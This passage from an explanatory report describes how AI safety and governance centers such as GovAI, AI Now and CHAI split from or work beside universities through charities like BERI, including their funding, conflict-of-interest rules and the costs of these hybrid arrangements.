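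GovAI has had influence under both hosts. GovAI says its early research on "cooperative AI", or how AI systems can help people and each other cooperate, led to the creation of a $15 million foundation. More recently, Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Some of GovAI's recent work would not have fit well in a philosophy faculty. In a 2025 report, GovAI's Luca Righetti estimated how AI might change the risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. He concluded that the annual probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gave many more science graduates the ability to make a dangerous virus and plan an attack. An estimate like this could help a government decide how strict to be with AI companies.

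GovAI continued to rely on its main donor after leaving Oxford. According to GovAI, Open Philanthropy had supplied most of its money. In its report for 2024, the center still wanted to reduce its reliance on a small number of donors and planned to hire a professional fundraiser.

### Dafoe's two roles

As a nonprofit, GovAI could let Dafoe advise it while he worked at DeepMind. He became GovAI's president and later chaired its advisory board. When GovAI announced its plans, a commenter objected that DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, while GovAI studies how governments should regulate such companies.

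GovAI responded with rules on conflicts of interest. Staff and affiliates with a moderate conflict must stay out of the decision, and those with a strong conflict must also not share their opinions on it. For example, if GovAI wanted to rank AI companies by how responsibly they behaved, Dafoe could not help decide whether to publish the ranking. GovAI also declined donations from for-profit organizations.

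Such rules work best for a single decision with an obvious conflict of interest. They help less when a researcher avoids a topic because it might embarrass the founder's employer. The ban on corporate donations did not help with this, because DeepMind's payments went to Dafoe, not to GovAI.

Dafoe left in 2024, when the advisory board became a formal board of directors, as did Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy. GovAI thanked both for their help during its first three years outside Oxford and did not connect their departures with conflicts of interest. Still, the new board had no member from an AI company or from GovAI's largest donor.

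Oxford's refusal to let Dafoe hold two posts therefore protected GovAI from a real problem, though it also helped drive the center out. Other universities have been more permissive. When Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now at New York University in 2017, Crawford was also a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker led a research group at Google, according to NYU Tandon. Both were on the university's engineering faculty.

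### AI Now's departure from New York University

The AI Now Institute has not publicly explained why it left New York University. It says only that it has operated independently since mid-2022, takes no money from corporate donors, and looks for good opportunities to influence policy. It also says it doesn't let past or present institutional partners dictate its research, but it does not accuse the university of having tried.

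AI Now may have left partly because its work changed. A group that wants to comment on bills and testify at hearings needs a university less than one trying to build an academic field. Two of AI Now's staff, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, went from the university's engineering school to the Federal Trade Commission as AI advisers, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Lina M. Khan Announces New Appointments in Agency Leadership Positions*, and they now run AI Now together.

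Like GovAI, the AI Now Institute became independent in stages. In autumn 2025, more than three years after leaving its university, it still named Aspiration, another nonprofit, as its fiscal sponsor. The institute is now a tax-exempt organization in its own right. Its first three board members were the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, the journalist Karen Hao and the law professor Veena Dubal.

A donor who encourages a center to leave its university can expect the move to take about three years. The center needs a sponsor willing to take it, money for lawyers and administrators, and new grants, because a university normally controls grants made to it. The staff also need to be able to leave. CSET's analysts could move to a new nonprofit fairly easily, but the professors and doctoral students at CHAI, in Berkeley, could not take their chairs and degree programs with them. A center like CHAI has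 more to gain from staying at its university and finding help outside it.

### Charities that work beside university centers

CHAI gets this help from BERI. Andrew Critch, who proved the theorem about cooperating programs, founded the charity in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy.

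The table shows how Berkeley and BERI divide the main functions.

| Function | Berkeley, including CHAI | BERI |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Professors, doctoral students and university staff | Contractors and some researchers and engineers |
| Supervision | CHAI's researchers decide what work they need | BERI chooses contractors and decides whether to keep them |
| Contracts | The university accepts its own grants | BERI accepts separate grants and signs contracts with workers |
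| Purchasing | The university buys what its staff and students need | BERI buys computing and other services for CHAI |

Open Philanthropy said it paid BERI because universities often have trouble spending money flexibly on technical and administrative help. In July 2017 it recommended $403,890 for BERI's work with CHAI. It added $250,000 for machine learning engineers in January 2019 (the date is from Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*). In November 2019 it recommended $705,000 more, partly for machine learning researchers whom BERI had hired, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

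Computing was the largest expense. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to help run it, and later added $500,000 over two years for CHAI interns' stipends, software and computing. The five grants total just under $3 million, about one-sixth as much as the funder's main grants to CHAI.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had a similar arrangement with Effective Ventures, the charity that sponsored GovAI. Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 for GPI's operating costs through the charity, and later supported the same costs with two grants through Effective Ventures and Oxford. Open Philanthropy does not say why it used the charity or who employed the staff it funded. Effective Ventures could receive money for GPI but could not keep an Oxford institute open, and GPI closed in 2025.

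A charity that hosts a center may also change its own plans. In late 2023 Effective Ventures announced that it would turn its projects into separate organizations, so GovAI would soon have had to leave even if it had wanted to stay.

### What BERI did for CHAI

BERI's first jobs for CHAI were small. In 2017 CHAI held a workshop outside Berkeley's normal working hours, and university staff were not available at short notice, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent CHAI a web developer while the center tried to hire one through the university. Until then Smitha Milli, an incoming Berkeley doctoral student, had maintained the website. The developer usually made changes the same day, which left Milli more time for research.

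Engineering was more important. BERI (2017) proposed hiring people to release CHAI's software, repeat published experiments and turn theoretical algorithms into working programs. This work can save a research group months of effort, but it does little for the career of a young academic who needs to publish. An engineer who plans to work in industry has more reason to take these jobs.

Without BERI, CHAI would have had to use Berkeley's hiring procedure or ask a student to do the work. With BERI, a researcher could ask the charity for help instead. Its director would consult advisers and decide whether the task was important and whether someone else could easily do it. If the director approved, BERI would hire a contractor, usually for a trial of about two months, and offer a longer contract if the work was good.

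This help was expensive at first. BERI asked for $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI and $162,490 for 18 months of its own core operations, which together equal the first grant of $403,890. Core operations added 67% to the cost of the contractors. If Berkeley had received the same grant under the funder's current 10% limit, it could have kept at most about $37,000 for overhead.

The comparison is a little unfair to BERI, because its core staff also found and managed contractors and planned to help other centers. BERI also offered to hire another $245,810 worth of contractors with the same core staff, which would have cut the added cost to 33%. Even so, BERI's appeal was speed and flexibility, not low overhead. Its core operations cost about $108,000 a year, roughly as much as two doctoral students at the national fellowship's rates.

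BERI's proposal did not list what still needed Berkeley's consent, but the university's legal position leaves little doubt about the main requirements. Berkeley still decided whom to admit as a student, whom to appoint as a professor and who could use its buildings. Experiments on people would still need the university's ethical review, even if CHAI hired an engineer through BERI. Berkeley would also have to provide space and power if CHAI wanted to put its new computers in a campus building.

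BERI also depended on Berkeley's goodwill. Gianna Kone, a university administrator who worked for Russell, welcomed its help. She thought an ongoing partner familiar with Berkeley's "contacts and policies" could fill gaps between what her department offered and what CHAI needed. A similar arrangement might have helped FHI when Oxford struggled to accept the grant for Jan Kulveit's software engineers, but a charity could not have renewed the contracts of FHI's philosophers.

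Other university groups have wanted the same help. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $70,000 to take on more of them. It wrote that BERI's services were "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels" in the grant description, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

### Researchers with posts in both kinds of center

GovAI has kept links to Oxford through people who also work for the university. Robert Trager co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, part of the university's Oxford Martin School. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), also lists him as GovAI's international governance lead and a senior research fellow at Oxford's school of government. Toby Ord is a senior researcher at the initiative and sits on GovAI's board.

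The initiative also gives them doctoral students to work with. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) reports that seven joined that year. One of the initiative's researchers also taught a course on AI safety in Oxford's engineering department.

Because the centers share staff, it is hard to tell which one produced a piece of research. Both list the same survey of experts on risk thresholds for advanced AI among their work, so a donor who added up their publications would count it twice. Jonas Freund of GovAI led the survey with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and Trager co-wrote it.

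The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle is an older example from outside AI safety. Paul Allen, Microsoft's co-founder, set it up as a nonprofit in 2014 and chose Oren Etzioni, a computer science professor at the University of Washington, to run it. Its researchers have often also held posts at the university, which lets the institute work with doctoral students while employing its own engineers.

### Professors who start nonprofits

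Yoshua Bengio and Jacob Steinhardt both founded nonprofits and kept their university positions. Bengio, who leads LawZero's scientific work, said he made it a nonprofit to protect its research from commercial and government pressure. LawZero aims to build an AI system that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. Building it requires much more engineering and computing than most university laboratories can provide.

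Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and a co-author of the MMLU test, founded Transluce in 2024 with Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at MIT. Transluce develops tools for studying what AI systems do and why. The founders wanted to make the tools public so outsiders could check AI systems without relying on the companies that built them. Steinhardt became chief executive and kept his position at Berkeley.

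The reasons both founders gave explain why they did not start a company better than why they did not start a university center, since a university can also publish its tools and resist commercial pressure. The freedom to hire engineers quickly and pay them well probably mattered too. LawZero and Transluce also needed a university's name less, because their founders already had strong academic reputations.

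A professor who runs a nonprofit must follow the university's rules on outside work. The University of California generally allows full-time professors 39 days of paid outside work in an academic year, or about one day a week. They also need approval before taking an executive post elsewhere. One day a week is enough to advise a center but rarely enough to run one, so a founder may need to take leave or go part-time at the university. Critch hoped to spend no more than one day a week managing BERI, so asked for money to hire a deputy.

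### The drawbacks of hybrid arrangements

Someone with two employers often has to choose between them. If a donor offers Trager money for a project on international agreements, he could take it to GovAI or to Oxford. Three of GovAI's five directors, Ord, Helen Toner and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, work at university centers that study similar subjects and might apply for the same grants. If all three stayed out of a decision about such a grant, only two directors would be left to make it.

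Hybrid arrangements also add administrative work. CHAI and BERI need separate accounts and personnel records, and a donor may have to make a grant to each. An intern with a stipend from BERI may still need a Berkeley supervisor, computer account and desk. The second organization is worthwhile only if it saves researchers more time than they spend dealing with it.

Contractors at a charity can have less protection than university employees. Berkeley needs just cause to dismiss a unionized researcher, while BERI could let a two-month trial end. This helps CHAI avoid a bad appointment, but it puts more of the risk on the engineer.

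Outsiders also have trouble judging whether the arrangement works. BERI planned to record which requests it refused, how satisfied researchers were and how much time it saved them, but to share this information only with its funders. Berkeley's public records would not normally include it.

Many of these arrangements depend on a few people. BERI changed directors in 2020 and continued its work for CHAI, which suggests that a charity with a clear set of services can keep operating after its founder leaves. The link between GovAI and Oxford would be weaker without Trager and Ord, and LawZero would find it hard to replace Bengio. A university can also withdraw permission for a second job at any time, and the researcher then has to give up one of the posts.
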